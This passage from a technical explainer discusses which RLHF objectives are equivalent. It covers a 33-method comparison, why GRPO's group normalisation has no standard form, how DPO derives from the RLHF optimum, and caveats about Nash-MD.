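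Training objectives can also be equivalent even when they look different. *When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?* (Gaikwad, 2025) compares 33 methods. Many of them start from a margin, the difference between the scores of two responses, then add a term for each response, multiply the margin by a weight, or apply an increasing function to it. If the weight depends only on the prompt, the method has a unique standard form, and two methods are equivalent when their standard forms match. Ten of the 33, including DPO, share the same standard form.

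GRPO has no such form, because its treatment of a pair depends on the rest of the group. If two responses earn 1 and 2 and a third earns 0, dividing the rewards by their standard deviation makes the gap between the first two 1.22. If the third earns 10, the gap is 0.25. Evenly spaced ranks also make the gap depend on the rest of the group. The gap between the first two responses is then 2 in both cases, but 4 if the third earns 1.5.

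The label "irreducible" needs care, though. Gaikwad also applies it to the original form of RLHF, but only because that method rewards single responses and so lies outside a framework built on pairs. DPO in fact comes from the same penalised optimum. Rearranging the formula for π\* gives

r(y) − r(z) = β log(π\*(y)/π₀(y)) − β log(π\*(z)/π₀(z)),

so DPO can put the right-hand side into the Bradley–Terry model and fit the language model directly to people's choices.

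Methods that share a standard form can also produce different trained models. Some of the ten methods collect new responses during training, so they learn from different data. Another of the ten, Nash-MD, is an algorithm for Nash learning from human feedback, and it can produce a different model from RLHF when labellers disagree. Gaikwad treats Nash-MD's comparisons as following the Bradley–Terry model, so the equivalence presumably holds only when a single reward function fits everyone's choices.
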